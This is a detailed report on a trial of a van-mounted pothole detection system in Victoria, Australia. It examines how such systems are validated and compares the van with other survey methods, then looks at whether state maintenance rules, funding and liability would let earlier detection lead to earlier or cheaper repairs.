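Formal tests usually measure how closely a system's results match a reference measurement, and how closely they match each other across runs over the same road. Lundberg and Andrén (2025) call these validity and repeatability in *Road surface monitoring equipment evaluation 2024 in Cologne*. Bathroom scales that always read 2 kg too high are repeatable but not valid. In Lundberg and Andrén's test of commercial systems, the ones using a car's own sensors, added accelerometers or phones did worse on both measures than dedicated laser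 and lidar systems.

In Australia, the main tests come from Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies. *The Australian 3D Roughness Experience* (Wix and Barlow, 2014) describes Austroads' two methods for validating a vehicle that measures roughness.

The reference device method uses five sections of road, each 500 m long, that cover a range of roughness. A crew measures them with a slow manual instrument, such as a Walking Profiler, to get the ground truth. The survey vehicle then drives each section at least five times at each of three speeds. For every 100 m, analysts compare the vehicle's average IRI with the reference and fit a straight line through the results. At each speed the vehicle has to meet three limits:

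- R² of at least 0.95, so that the points lie close to the line.
- A slope between 0.95 and 1.05, so that an extra unit of roughness on the road adds about one unit to the reading.
- An intercept within 0.25 metres per kilometre of zero, so that the readings are not all too high or too low.

R² alone would not be enough. A vehicle that doubled every reading would have a perfect R² and fail on the slope.

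The loop method is quicker. The vehicle drives a route of at least 10 km five times, and analysts compare its averages with those from a reference vehicle. R² again has to reach 0.95, and the average difference can't exceed 5%. Victoria uses an adapted version of this test.

Wix and Barlow tried both methods in June 2014 on a laser system from the Canadian company Pavemetrics, using roads around Nar Nar Goon and Pakenham, south-east of Melbourne. The system passed the loop test easily, with an R² of 0.97 and an average difference of 0.4%. It failed the reference device test, with an R² between 0.933 and 0.944 at the three speeds. The ground truth was already 15 months old, and the road may have changed. A second profiler on the same vehicle had passed at those sites in 2013 but failed this time too. Potholes can change much faster than the roughness of a whole section, so a test of RoughSense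 would need ground truth that is only days old.

Those limits come from the 2007 and 2011 editions of the methods. Austroads replaced both in 2016, and the 2016 editions were still on its list of test methods in June 2026. The list also has tests for rutting and automated crack detection, but none for potholes. The crack test, Austroads' *Pavement Crack Measurement with an Automated Crack Detection System* (2016), covers software that analyses road images, as RoughSense's does. Operators typically report its results for every 100 m, which is suitable for comparing roads but too coarse to show whether a particular detection was right.

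Profilometers need further checks after they first pass validation. Austroads' *Pavement Roughness Repeatability and Bias Checks for an Inertial Profilometer* (2016) includes a check for readings that drift over time. *Determination of Pavement Surface Roughness Using the Laser Profiler* (2015), from South Australia's Department of Planning, Transport and Infrastructure, required that check every month, a repeatability check every six months, and a new validation after each yearly calibration or change of equipment. Operators also had to bounce the stationary vehicle 10 to 12 times before each day's work and confirm that the profiler measured almost no roughness. Drift would be a particular problem for RoughSense, because an accelerometer whose readings slowly rose would make unchanged potholes seem to get worse.

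### The British approval trials

In England, BSI's *Road condition monitoring (RCM) data specification* (2024), usually known as PAS 2161, allows any type of sensor, as long as its results fit a common scale from category 1 (no deterioration) to category 5 (severe deterioration). Councils use the scale to report the condition of their roads to the government.

Muller and colleagues describe trials that determined which technologies councils could use. The routes covered almost 300 km in Cumberland, Essex and Liverpool. Between seven and nine engineers rated each route, and their most common rating became the benchmark. The researchers excluded lengths of road that crews had repaired during the trial. They gave the companies about a fifth of the benchmark to calibrate their systems. They later shared all the Essex ratings too, so they left Essex out of the scoring.

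To pass, a technology had to meet all of these marks:

- It gave the same category as the engineers on at least 60% of 100 m lengths, and came within one category on at least 90%.
- It met the same two marks against a second benchmark, which the researchers built from nine technologies that agreed well with each other and with the engineers.
- Over three runs of the same roads, it gave the same category every time on at least half of the lengths, and three different categories on no more than 5%.

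It also had to pass two of four further tests, which covered the overall spread of ratings and recall averaged over the five categories. Nine of the 25 technologies were approved. Ten of the 25 were portable devices fitted to a vehicle to monitor roads, and five of those passed. RoughSense would probably belong to this group.

Some of these marks are easier to meet than they sound. The engineers put 46% of lengths in category 1, 34% in category 2 and 19% in category 3, so a system that called every length category 2 would be within one category about 99% of the time. It would pass the 90% mark, though it would fail the exact-match test with 34%. Only about 1% of lengths, or roughly 30 out of 3,000, were in categories 4 and 5, so the trials had few chances to test whether a system recognises the worst roads. The Department for Transport also chose the pass marks after seeing the results, partly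 by looking for natural gaps in the scores and considering how many technologies would pass.

Muller and colleagues use "precision" to mean the share of road lengths on which a technology matches the benchmark. This differs from the precision of a defect detector, and a system could do well on their measure without locating any potholes correctly.

### A test for this trial

RoughSense reports individual defects, so a fair test would have to check individual defects. It could borrow the independent inspectors, repeat runs and withheld results from the formal schemes:

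1. The engineers fix the software, its confidence thresholds and the rule for matching a detection to a real defect before the test starts.
2. They choose stretches at random from the roads the van uses, with both sprayed seals and asphalt. Some stretches should look sound, because a test on bad roads alone would produce too few false alarms.
3. At least two inspectors walk each stretch separately, without seeing any of the system's reports, and record the type, size and position of every defect. They settle their disagreements before anyone looks at the system's results.
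4. Within a few days, the van drives each stretch at least five times, including in rain and poor light. Orlando flags defects as usual but can't see the alerts. The engineers leave out anything that a crew repairs between the inspection and the drives.
5. The engineers publish precision and recall for each type and size of defect, both for a single pass and for all the passes together.
6. The inspectors return some months later and record which cracks and ruts have become potholes. The engineers then count how many of the new potholes the system had reported at the earlier stage, and how many of its early warnings came to nothing.

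Walking the roads would take the most effort. To measure a recall of around 70% to within 10 percentage points, the inspectors would need about 81 real defects of each type (1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1²). If a road has two potholes per kilometre, they would have to walk about 40 km for potholes alone. The return visit would probably also fall after the trial ends in January.

Checking a random 50 of the sites already in the log would take much less work, little more than a week for one inspector at an hour per site. It would give the trial its first independent estimate of precision, provided the inspector could tell a repaired defect from one that was never there.

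## How does a sensor on a patrol van compare with other ways of checking roads?

A patrol van can film some roads several times a week without making extra trips. But its routes depend on where cars break down, and its sensors detect only damage that shows at the surface or shakes the vehicle. The table compares the van with the main alternatives, including the iPAVe, a survey truck that measures how far a road bends under a heavy axle.

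| Method | What it measures | How often | Cost | Tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Visible defects, with exact sizes if they stop | Yearly for state planning; other checks vary | Staff time | Engineers often disagree about overall condition |
| Public reports | Hazards that people notice | Any time, mostly on busy roads | Low, apart from sorting reports | Unknown |
| iPAVe truck | Roughness, ruts, cracks and strength | Every year or two | High; specialist truck and crew | Moderate agreement with older strength tests |
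| Cameras on fleets | Visible defects | Weekly or fortnightly on fixed routes | Lower, according to the schemes | "Over 70 per cent" in one early trial |
| Ordinary cars | Mainly roughness | Often on busy roads | No survey vehicle needed | Fair for roughness; tests continue in Ireland |
| RoughSense van | Visible defects and jolts | Often on some roads, rarely on others | Not published | Not published |

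### Inspectors and the public

An inspector who stops at a pothole can measure its width and depth, test whether the surface around it is soft, and look for a blocked drain, but this takes time. In West Sussex, England, inspectors look for defects as they drive, then stop to photograph them and record the details by hand. Some have to leave their vehicles on busy roads, according to West Sussex County Council's *New AI technology trial aims to make West Sussex road inspections safer*.

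Inspectors' judgements also vary. In the British trials that Muller and colleagues ran, it took at least five or six engineers to produce a representative rating of a road's condition. Inspectors don't visit every road often, so a pothole can form and grow between visits. *Maintaining State-Controlled Roadways*, an older report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO), reported that regional officers inspected the state roads in their area once a year to prepare funding programs.

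Members of the public use the roads every day, and their reports cost a council little to collect, but drivers mostly notice potholes once they are already a problem. Rensen (2021), in *Machine learning*, makes the same point about council inspections in New South Wales, where councils often learn of a defect only once it is a risk. Public reports may also include several about the same pothole and miss those on quiet roads.

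### How the iPAVe truck measures bending

Every loaded wheel pushes the road down slightly, and the surface springs back once the wheel passes. A road with a soft base usually bends more. Engineers traditionally measure this bending with a falling weight deflectometer, a machine that stops on the road, drops a known weight and records how far the surface moves. It tests one point at a time and blocks traffic.

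The iPAVe (Intelligent Pavement Assessment Vehicle) measures the same kind of movement while driving. NTRO's *iPAVE* describes a truck and trailer with a heavy load over a single rear axle and lasers aimed at both wheel paths. A German version puts 10 tonnes on the axle and uses 11 lasers, according to the University of Wuppertal's *Traffic Speed Deflectometer (TSD)*.

The lasers don't measure the depth of the dip directly. They use the Doppler effect, a change in the frequency of reflected light, to measure how fast the surface is moving down as the wheel approaches. Software then calculates the slope of the dip at each laser:

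slope = downward speed of the surface ÷ speed of the truck

At 80 km/h the truck moves 22.2 m a second. If the surface under one laser is sinking at 10 mm a second, the road there slopes down towards the wheel by 10 ÷ 22.2, or 0.45 mm per metre. The slope changes along the dip, so the software fits a curve through the readings from several lasers and adds up the slopes to find the depth.

The trailer's bouncing would hide such small movements. One laser therefore points at road far enough from the loaded axle to be treated as unbent. Any vertical speed it records must come from the trailer, so the software subtracts that speed from the other readings. A gyroscope corrects for tilt in the beam that holds the lasers.

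Slow traffic weakens the signal. At 40 km/h, the same dip would make the surface sink at only 5 mm a second. Main Roads WA's *Improving our Data Asset Management* reports that when the truck surveyed the metropolitan area in Western Australia, traffic controllers tracked it and gave it green lights to keep it at 40 km/h or more.

The truck also records roughness, rutting, surface texture and cracking on the same trip, and its ground-penetrating radar collects data on the layers below.

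### Accuracy and coverage of the truck

Wix (2019), in *Use of traffic speed deflection data in Australia*, compared the truck's readings with falling weight tests in Queensland. Wix worked for the Australian Road Research Board, which ran the truck at the time. Agreement depended heavily on the type of pavement:

- R² was 0.59 for a seal over a cement-treated base.
- It was 0.52 for asphalt over crushed rock.
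- It was 0.40 for a seal over crushed rock, the design of most Victorian main roads.
- It was only 0.01 for a seal over a base stabilised with foamed bitumen.

Some of the disagreement arises because a rolling wheel and a falling weight load the road differently. Wix cites engineers at the New South Wales roads agency who had "very high" confidence in the truck for identifying weak areas, but wanted more work before using it to design repairs. The same presentation includes a caution from New Zealand to use the results to rank roads, not as absolute measurements. Austroads (2016) requires calibration, validation and ongoing drift checks for these trucks.

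In Queensland, the truck tested between 18,500 and 19,200 km of road each year from 2015 to 2018. In 2023, the Victorian government sent it over more than 8,400 km to compare the roads with their condition in 2021, before severe floods (Victorian Government, *High-Tech Help For Victoria's Road Recovery*, 2023). It is unclear when Victoria last repeated the survey. When a committee member asked at a parliamentary hearing whether there had been a new one in 2025–26, the transport department's secretary was not personally familiar with the work (Parliament of Victoria, 2026).

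A survey's result can depend on which roads it covers. The state opposition reported that 91% of the roads in the 2023 survey were in poor or very poor condition, according to the Camperdown Chronicle's *Road frustrations continue to grow* (2024). VAGO's *Maintaining State Roads* put the figure for the whole state network at about 48% in 2024. Both figures could be right. The first covers about 7,600 km of road and the second about 11,000 km, so the truck may have surveyed many of the worst roads. The two assessments may also have used different scales.

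Published costs are scarce. The Victorian Government gave no price for the iPAVe, but called it a cheaper way to collect road data because it takes all its measurements in one trip at highway speed. Simpson and Sterling (2024) argue in *AI Defect Assessment for Natural Disaster Recovery Funding and Road Maintenance* that cost and slow data delivery keep councils from running laser, radar and similar surveys more than once every six months. Simpson works for a council that uses AI cameras, and Sterling works for Retina Visions, which sells them.

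### Why a van cannot measure strength

A light van barely bends the road. A truck's 10-tonne axle puts about 5 tonnes on each side, while a 3-tonne van puts roughly 0.75 tonnes on each wheel. If bending is proportional to load, a road that sinks 0.45 mm under the truck would sink about 0.07 mm under the van.

The van's accelerometer could not detect even a deeper dip, because the dip travels with the wheel. On a road of constant strength, the wheel stays at the same depth in its dip, so the van's body neither rises nor falls. The accelerometer would give the same reading on a road that was weak throughout as on a strong one. If the road changed from strong to weak, the wheel would sink a few hundredths of a millimetre further, but vibration from the stone chips in a sprayed seal would hide such a small change.

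A camera doesn't help, since the tyre covers the deepest part of the dip and the movement is far smaller than a pixel.

RoughSense can only infer that a pavement is weak from visible damage, such as crocodile cracking or a growing rut. This inference can be wrong, because a new seal can hide a weak base and an old seal can crack over a strong one. An engineer would still need a strength test or a pit dug in the pavement before choosing between sealing the cracks and rebuilding the road.

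### What became of Asset AI

Asset AI in New South Wales is the large Australian scheme most similar to the Pothole Patrol. It began with a preliminary trial in 2021, when four councils put cameras on vehicles such as garbage trucks and tested technology from seven suppliers. Rensen, who managed a body that ran the trial, reported "over 70 per cent accuracy in defect identification" after people checked the results by eye. This appears to be the only accuracy figure published for the scheme. Rensen did not define accuracy or give separate figures for each supplier or type of defect. If the figure is the share of reports that the checkers considered correct, it measures precision and does not show how many defects were missed.

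The next trial, in 2022, used 32 public buses. The mayor of Canterbury-Bankstown, in Sydney, hoped weekly checks would replace an expensive audit done every four years, and the state government expected to offer the technology to every council in late 2023, according to iTnews' *NSW gov puts sensors on buses to find future potholes*.

The NSW scheme moved to a further pilot in 2023 with two councils, Canterbury-Bankstown and the rural city of Griffith. Canterbury-Bankstown put the cameras on street sweepers. The consulting firm Deloitte built the software, which ranks defects by severity and risk. The NSW Government hoped to get a fortnightly picture of all local roads and eventually to predict potholes before they formed. *Machine-learning driving better road maintenance* (Cook, 2024) quotes the mayor as saying that early results showed the AI could detect potholes, cracks, faded lines,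 damaged signs and graffiti, but it gives no error rates.

The scheme has since grown slowly. FST Media's *TfNSW seeks camera tech supplier for Asset AI program* reported that Transport for NSW, the state transport agency, sought a panel of companies to fit cameras to more vehicles. In *MidCoast Council using AI and waste trucks to map roads*, Buswell (2026) describes the pilot as complete and a second, "Beta" phase as under way. MidCoast Council, a participant with more than 3,600 km of roads, put cameras on its waste trucks. The council used before-and-after pictures as evidence of damage from a 2025 flood, a benefit that doesn't depend on detecting every pothole.

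Digital NSW's *Asset AI*, a state government page, calls the system's expansion "measured and steady". It claims that the system can update road-condition data every 24 hours and that most participating councils cover their whole network every two weeks. ITS Australia's *Asset AI® Software Platform for Transport for NSW*, an entry for Deloitte, adds that the software has combined more than 70,000 defects into 10,000 prioritised tasks. Grouping about seven defects into each task would make the list easier for a crew to use. The entry does not give the number of false alarms or of tasks that led to a repair.

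The cameras have not replaced other surveys. In October 2026, MidCoast Council finished a three-week survey of its road network with a special vehicle to help decide which repairs were most needed, according to NBN News' *Midcoast Council uses unique vehicle to collect road data* (2026).

### Queensland, Moreton Bay and West Sussex

Queensland's Autonomous Defect Logging uses phones behind the windscreens of inspectors' vehicles to take pictures of the road. RoadTek, the state's road maintenance business, introduced it between August 2023 and March 2024. Software examines the pictures and sends possible defects to RoadTek's maintenance system, where inspectors approve or reject each one before crews see it. Young reports that inspectors spend less time outside their vehicles, but gives no figure for the time saved.

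The inspectors' decisions should already provide an estimate of precision. If they rejected 200 of 1,000 detections, precision would be about 80%, assuming they judged the pictures correctly. RoadTek does not appear to have published the number of rejections.

Moreton Bay, north of Brisbane, has published the clearest repair figures. The council began fitting dashcams to its collection trucks in 2019, and now has them on all 14 recycling trucks, which repeat the same routes every fortnight. Cook (2026), in *Pothole repairs powered by AI boost road safety*, gives the council's count of potholes repaired over six months:

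| How the council found the pothole | Repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Its own inspections | 6,812 | 53% |
| AI on trucks | 4,547 | 35% |
| Customer reports | 1,537 | 12% |
| Total | 12,896 | 100% |

These figures show that AI detections lead to repairs, but not that the cameras led the council to repair 4,547 extra potholes, since inspectors or residents might have found many of them later. The 35% figure also isn't the system's recall, because some of the other potholes may have been on roads the trucks don't use, or an inspector may have found them before the next truck came past. A council could learn more by recording every method that found each pothole and the date each method first found it.

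West Sussex has put dashboard cameras in eight inspection vehicles for a trial lasting several years. The AI sends possible defects to the council's maintenance system for inspectors to check. The council plans to measure miles inspected per shift, repeat visits, reporting speed and inspector safety. These measures would show whether the cameras make inspectors more productive, but the council does not list precision or recall. Its announcement, last updated in October 2026, contains no results.

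None of these schemes appears to have published both precision and recall. The City of Parramatta, in western Sydney, may come closer. It plans to put a camera on a street sweeper and first test image quality, false alarms, duplicate detections and missed defects, according to The Weekly Times' *Potholes put in picture with smart tech trial* (2026). Later stages could add mapping and severity ratings.

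Victoria's transport department has also used AI on road pictures, through a contract with the company Fedasen that began in 2022. Ramasubbu, Zarrin and Aloustani (2026), in *AI-Driven Road Infrastructure Asset Data Collection*, report accuracy above 95% for the type, category and measured details of roadside and other assets. One of them works for the department and the other two for Fedasen. Their figure comes from checks on recorded assets, so it does not measure how many potholes the software finds.

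### Data from ordinary cars

Carmakers can collect movement data from vehicles that people already own. This could cover far more roads than one van, and averaging data from many cars reduces the effect of any one driver or suspension. *TII’s new transformative approach to National Road Network (NRN) condition data collection* describes how Transport Infrastructure Ireland, the national roads agency, is using roughness data from Volkswagen vehicles, supplied by NIRA Dynamics.

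The agency's pilot covers 1,000 km of road in Galway, Clare and Limerick. *AI-Driven Asset Intelligence* (O'Dea and Smyth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency's engineers were still comparing the cars' roughness figures with those from a survey vehicle. Mahlberg's comparison suggests that connected cars can at least separate rough roads from smooth ones. But these cars, like the phones in Monash University's Melbourne trial, measure roughness and would miss most fine cracks.

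Ireland covers that gap with a separate AI video survey, which recorded 6,600 km in 2025. It still runs yearly laser surveys and assesses road strength with falling weight tests, radar and drilled samples. O'Dea and Smyth present the new data as a supplement to these surveys, which is also a more realistic role for RoughSense.

### How far would more vans go?

RACV already pays for its patrol vans to be on the road, and they tend to use busy roads, where a pothole affects more people. But they go where vehicles break down, so they don't cover every street once a fortnight. A recycling truck has a fixed route, so a council knows which streets it has checked and when. In Moreton Bay, 14 trucks serve an area with more than 3,800 km of council roads, which is about 270 km per truck if their routes cover the whole network. A patrol van could drive the same distance and leave many streets unchecked.

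A simple estimate shows the difference. It assumes that:

- a district has 1,000 km of road, of which 200 km are main roads;
- each van records 500 km a month, as the trial van did on average;
- 80% of that driving is on the main roads;
- within each group of roads, the vans' passes fall at random.

The share of roads that get at least one pass is then 1 − e^(−p), where p is the average number of passes per road and e is about 2.718. With one van, p is 2 a month on main roads (400 km of driving on 200 km of road) and 0.125 on side roads (100 km on 800 km).

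| Vans | Main roads passed in a month | Side roads passed | All roads passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 12% | 27% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 46% | 57% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 71% | 77% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 92% | 93% |

The first few vans add a lot of coverage, but after that much of the extra driving repeats main roads. If the same driving were spread evenly over the district, five vans would reach 92% of roads. If the system needed four passes to confirm a defect, as MIT's did, even 20 vans would cover only about 24% of side roads at least four times in a month.

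State and council roads in Victoria total about 158,000 km, based on the Victorian Parliamentary Budget Office's figures. Covering 93% of them each month would take about 3,150 vans, at 20 vans per 1,000 km. If each van recorded 100 km on each of 26 working days, about 600 would be enough. The number could be higher because vans would rarely travel on some remote roads, where there are few breakdowns.

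A simpler way for a council to survey all its roads is to have staff drive along them and take photographs. Staff at Uralla Shire Council, in rural New South Wales, photographed their entire road network at 10-metre intervals in one week in April 2026, according to the council's *A smarter way to manage our assets* (2026). On the Mornington Peninsula, the shire could use similar drives or its waste trucks for side streets. Patrol vans would be more useful to the state transport department, which manages the main roads the vans pass most often.

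## Would earlier detection lead to earlier or cheaper repairs in Victoria?

After a defect is detected, the road manager still has to decide whether it is serious enough to repair and, if so, find the money and a crew. Frankston-Flinders Road, where defects were most common in the trial, is a good place to examine these steps.

### Who manages Frankston-Flinders Road

Mornington Peninsula Shire's *Road maintenance* lists it as a state-managed road, along with Balnarring Road, Coolart Road and Bittern-Dromana Road. The state has only about 350 km of road on the peninsula, compared with the shire's 1,730 km, but state roads carry much more traffic, so many of RoughSense's detections are probably on roads that the shire doesn't repair.

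The Road Management Act 2004 gives road managers a duty to inspect, maintain and repair their public roads. Each manager can publish a plan that sets out how often it will inspect roads and which defects it will act on. Mornington Peninsula Shire's latest plan, adopted in October 2025, covers more than 1,700 km of local roads (*Shire adopts updated Road Management Plan*, 2025), but not Frankston-Flinders Road.

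The Department of Transport's *Road Management Plan 2021* (2021) contains the state's road maintenance standards. The department considered its budget as well as safety when it set them, so they are not an engineer's view of the best time to repair a road. In its advocacy material, Mornington Peninsula Shire (2025) describes the state's maintenance standard as lower than its own.

The state sorts its roads into five maintenance categories, with category 1 the most important. The Department of Transport and Planning's *Road Maintenance Category* (2024) puts Frankston-Flinders Road in category 2 near Frankston and category 3 from Baxter to Flinders. Tyabb, Hastings, Bittern and Balnarring are on the category 3 part, where the plan requires a hazard inspection every seven days.

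### One pothole under the state's rules

A pothole in a traffic lane of a sealed road reaches the state's intervention level, and counts as a "hazard", when it is more than 300 mm across and more than 100 mm deep. The department has four hours to respond on a category 1 road, 24 hours on category 2, seven days on categories 3 and 4, and 30 days on category 5. The time runs from when the department finds the hazard or someone reports it. Crews have to repair the hole if feasible or warn drivers about it, for example with signs or a lower speed limit, so the department can meet the deadline without repairing the hole.

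The plan sets no deadline for smaller potholes. Its list of hazards does not include cracks, and it counts a rut only if it is more than 100 mm deep under a 3 m straight edge. These limits exclude almost all the early damage that RoughSense is meant to find.

Suppose the van detects a pothole at Bittern that is 350 mm across and 40 mm deep, and the hole deepens by 2 mm a day. (The growth rate is invented, and the table leaves out the 10% margin that the plan allows on its times.)

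| Day | Depth | Position under the state's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 mm | The van detects the hole; no deadline |
| 5 | 50 mm | Still no deadline |
| 30 | 100 mm | About to become a hazard |
| 37 | 114 mm | The weekly inspection should have found it by now |
| 44 | 128 mm | Latest date to repair it or warn drivers |

The van finds the hole a month before it becomes a hazard, but the plan doesn't require the department to act on that warning. The van can still shorten the wait for the next inspection. If RACV reported the hole on the day it became a hazard, the seven-day deadline would start up to a week sooner. This would also require the system to measure depth well enough to tell a 90 mm hole from a 110 mm one.

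A council might act much earlier. Under Sterling's example of a council rule, the same hole would qualify for repair on day 5, and the council would then have 5 to 50 days to fix it, depending on the road. Sterling, whose company sells detection systems, argues that Victorian councils have adopted these systems more slowly than New South Wales councils because phone cameras measure a pothole's dimensions poorly.

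### The queue for smaller defects

Four companies do most of the routine maintenance on state roads. According to VAGO's September 2026 audit, the department pays them a fixed amount for inspections and hazards, and a variable amount that depends partly on how many other defects they repair. After hazards, contractors must prioritise defects that are near intersections, are in busy shopping or tourist areas, or have drawn several independent complaints. They rank the rest by severity, age, location and complaints.

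The contracts also state that no defect should remain for more than 1.5 times the average age of defects of its type. If potholes wait 40 days on average, the limit is 60 days, but if contractors take twice as long to repair all of them, the limit rises to 120. The department could not show VAGO that it checks whether contractors follow this rule, and only one of the four contractors had given the department its method for ranking defects. So it is hard to predict how soon a small pothole would be repaired after RoughSense reported it.

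The department plans larger works, such as resurfacing and rebuilding, separately, by combining the results of modelling software with a list from staff inspections. The software does not use records of individual defects, so RoughSense's detections would not affect its results even if the department received them. It also favours roads in categories 1 and 2, which puts most of Frankston-Flinders Road at a disadvantage. Staff can depart from its results, and VAGO describes one case in which they preferred category 3 roads that were close to failing and had drawn many complaints.

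Mornington Peninsula Shire says the department advised in October 2024 that it would repair only hazards on the peninsula's state roads. That may have changed since the government increased funding in August 2026. The shire's *Roadworks and closures* also lists night-time rebuilding work by the state at Balnarring, on Frankston-Flinders Road and Coolart Road, between May 2026 and April 2027. This work was scheduled to start three months before the trial began, so repairs there would not show that RoughSense had influenced the department.

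### How a report affects liability

The department's deadlines don't start while only RMIT and RACV hold the data. Once the department receives a report of a hazard, it has to respond by the deadline and can no longer argue that it didn't know about the danger. A dated picture could also help an injured driver show how long a hole had been there. After someone gives notice of an incident, the road manager inspects the site and prepares a condition report (Victorian Government, 2026). The van's video could show what the road looked like before the incident.

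A road manager does not have to repair a defect immediately after learning of it. A manager that has followed a reasonable plan is in a stronger legal position. A hole 60 mm deep is below the state's intervention level, so detecting it earlier would not by itself require the department to repair it.

Managers therefore have some reason to be wary of unchecked data. Suppose a system sends 1,000 reports a month, 50 of them about real hazards. Someone has to check all 1,000 in time to meet the deadlines for those 50. If nobody does, the manager could be in a worse position in court than if it had never received the reports.

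Few drivers recover the cost of damage to their cars. The Nationals Victoria's *Roads still going backwards and costing Victorians every day* reports that 2% of claims succeed, citing a parliamentary hearing. The party was in opposition and campaigning on the issue. The rate is probably low partly because the Act excludes property damage below a threshold that rises with inflation.

### Rules for street video

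A camera that films the road can also film people, houses and number plates. If someone could reasonably identify a person from the video, it counts as personal information under privacy law. The federal Privacy Act 1988 covers large private organisations such as RACV, and Victoria's Privacy and Data Protection Act 2014 covers state departments, councils and public universities. Both Acts broadly require organisations to collect only the information they need, keep it secure, and delete it or remove identifying details when they no longer need it.

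Victoria's Surveillance Devices Act 1999 restricts filming private activities, which generally don't include outdoor activities. The rules for sound are stricter, and a microphone in the van could pick up a private conversation between the driver and a stranded motorist.

RoughSense does not need faces or number plates to find a crack, so the software could crop or blur them out before the pictures leave the van. The location data also need protection because they show the driver's movements through the working day and the places where RACV members broke down, which may include their homes.

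### The condition of state roads

VAGO found that about 48% of the state network was in poor or very poor condition in 2024, up from 39% in 2021. These figures are for "remaining useful life", an estimate of how many years a road has left before it needs a lower speed limit or weight restrictions to stay safe. The department rates a road as poor if it has 5 to 15 years left, and very poor if it has less than 5. The survey's other measures changed much less:

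| Measure | Poor or very poor in 2021 | Poor or very poor in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining useful life | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| Roughness | 22.4% | 23.7% |
| Texture | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| Cracking | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Rutting | 6.9% | 8.5% |

Cracking improved slightly while the roads' structural condition got much worse. One possible reason is that resurfacing covers cracks without strengthening the base. RoughSense can't measure strength, so it could miss many of the roads that most need rebuilding.

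The share of roads rated very poor for remaining useful life rose from 26% to 37%. The department's standards generally call for rebuilding these roads within one or two years. Detecting a new crack early helps little on a road that already needs rebuilding, so the technology would be most useful on roads that are still fairly sound.

In 2024, about 10.3% of the network was rough enough to need rebuilding under the department's standards, but crews rebuilt only 0.4% in the 2024–25 season. At that rate, rebuilding those roads would take about 26 years, even if no others became too rough. From 2022–23 to 2024–25, spending on renewing pavements averaged 16% of their depreciation.

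In 2026–27, the government allocated $1.04 billion to managing its road assets, including bridges, signs and traffic signals. Barton (2026), in *Victoria's Transport Infrastructure*, puts the cost of replacing those assets at about $109.5 billion, so the allocation is a little under 1% of that. The department estimated that it would need more than $3 billion a year to keep pavements in their current condition and replace assets at the end of their lives.

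### The 500,000-pothole target

On 30 August 2026, Premier Ben Carroll announced an extra $352 million to double the number of potholes fixed this year from 250,000 (Borthwick 2026, *MP offers 'pothole tracker' to Premier*). The deadline for reaching 500,000 is the end of January 2027, according to Yaghoubi's Victoria University article. The government planned to recover part of the cost by delaying three level crossing projects for a year.

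The opposition Coalition promised a million pothole repairs and $5 billion for road maintenance over four years. Spread evenly, that is $1.25 billion a year. Even if this were added to the original $1.04 billion, the total would be about $2.3 billion, well below the department's estimate. The state election was scheduled for 28 November, two months before the pothole deadline, so whoever won would be responsible for meeting the target.

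A target for filled potholes does little to encourage prevention, because sealing a crack before it becomes a pothole doesn't count towards the total. Filling the same pothole twice may count as two. The target is also hard to compare with VAGO's figures. Contractors recorded roughly 120,000 repaired defects of all kinds between January 2025 and June 2026, or about 85,000 a year. This is far fewer than the target of 250,000 potholes, possibly because a single record can cover several defects in the same place.

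### What early repair could save

Engineers often describe a road's ageing with a deterioration curve, a graph of its condition over time. A typical curve falls slowly at first and then steeply, because water and traffic do more damage once the surface has opened. A simple invented example is:

condition = 100 − 60 × (age ÷ 20)³

This road scores 100 when new, about 93 after 10 years, 75 after 15 and 40 after 20. Its score falls more than four times as much in the last five years as in the first ten. Sealing the surface at 15 years could keep water out before this faster decline. At 20 years, the base may already be too weak for a new surface to help.

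Roads vary much more than the curve shows. Good drainage can keep a cracked road sound for years, and a flood can ruin one that looked healthy. The curve is therefore more useful for planning work across a network than for predicting when one road will fail.

Public figures allow rough estimates of two repair costs:

- **Filling a pothole costs about $1,400.** This is the extra $352 million divided by the extra 250,000 repairs. The true average may be lower, because part of the money is for bringing maintenance back in-house, as Koenig (2026), in *Audit confirms what South Gippsland already knew about its roads*, reported.
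- **Rebuilding a road costs about $1.4 million per kilometre.** The department spent $130.4 million on this work in 2024–25 and rebuilt 0.4% of about 23,000 km, or 92 km. Because the 0.4% is rounded, the cost could be anywhere from about $1.3 million to $1.6 million.

At these prices, rebuilding 100 m of road costs as much as filling 100 potholes.

The cost of sealing a crack depends on its length and on how many others a crew can seal on the same visit. But the price of a pothole repair limits what sealing is worth. If one crack in ten would become a pothole, and sealing always prevents this, sealing ten cracks saves one $1,400 repair, so each seal is worth up to $140. If engineers could pick out cracks with a 50% chance of becoming potholes, each seal would be worth up to $700. Predicting which cracks will become potholes could therefore save money even if finding cracks alone did not.

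Delaying a rebuild can save much more. Suppose 100 m of road needs rebuilding now at a cost of $140,000, or in five years if a crew had sealed it in time. With an interest rate of 4% a year, paying later saves:

140,000 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.04⁵) ≈ $25,000

Early sealing would save up to about $25,000 on this section, less the interest on paying for the seal earlier. If it worked half the time, it would save half as much on average. On a road with a weak base, it might save nothing.

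Repair costs depend on the choice of treatment as well as the timing. "Major patching", in which crews dig out and replace weak sections of pavement, costs considerably more per square metre than resurfacing or rebuilding, because each patch has high set-up costs. VAGO describes it as poor value when a lot of work is needed. Detecting several weak spots early could help the department treat a whole stretch at once instead of sending a crew back for each one.

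VAGO and Yaghoubi both favour prevention, and the engineering case for it is strong. But neither compares similar Victorian roads with and without early treatment, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

### Crashes and damage to vehicles

VAGO says poor roads raise the risk of crashes. A worn surface makes it harder to brake, especially for motorcyclists, and wet ruts reduce grip. These are good reasons to expect more crashes on poor roads, but they don't show how many crashes poor surfaces cause or how many of them earlier repairs would prevent.

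RACV's 2026 *My Country Road* survey can't provide those numbers either, because it is a poll of motorists. More than 6,000 people identified the country roads they considered most dangerous. They chose from 52 sections that RACV and the Australian Automobile Association had shortlisted using traffic and crash data, or nominated others. Respondents were concerned about overtaking and roadside vegetation as well as the road surface. They ranked the Princes Highway between Colac and Camperdown as the most dangerous, and RACV's James Williams said that section needed duplicating to freeway standard, which a pothole detector would not help with. No road on the Mornington Peninsula was in the top ten.

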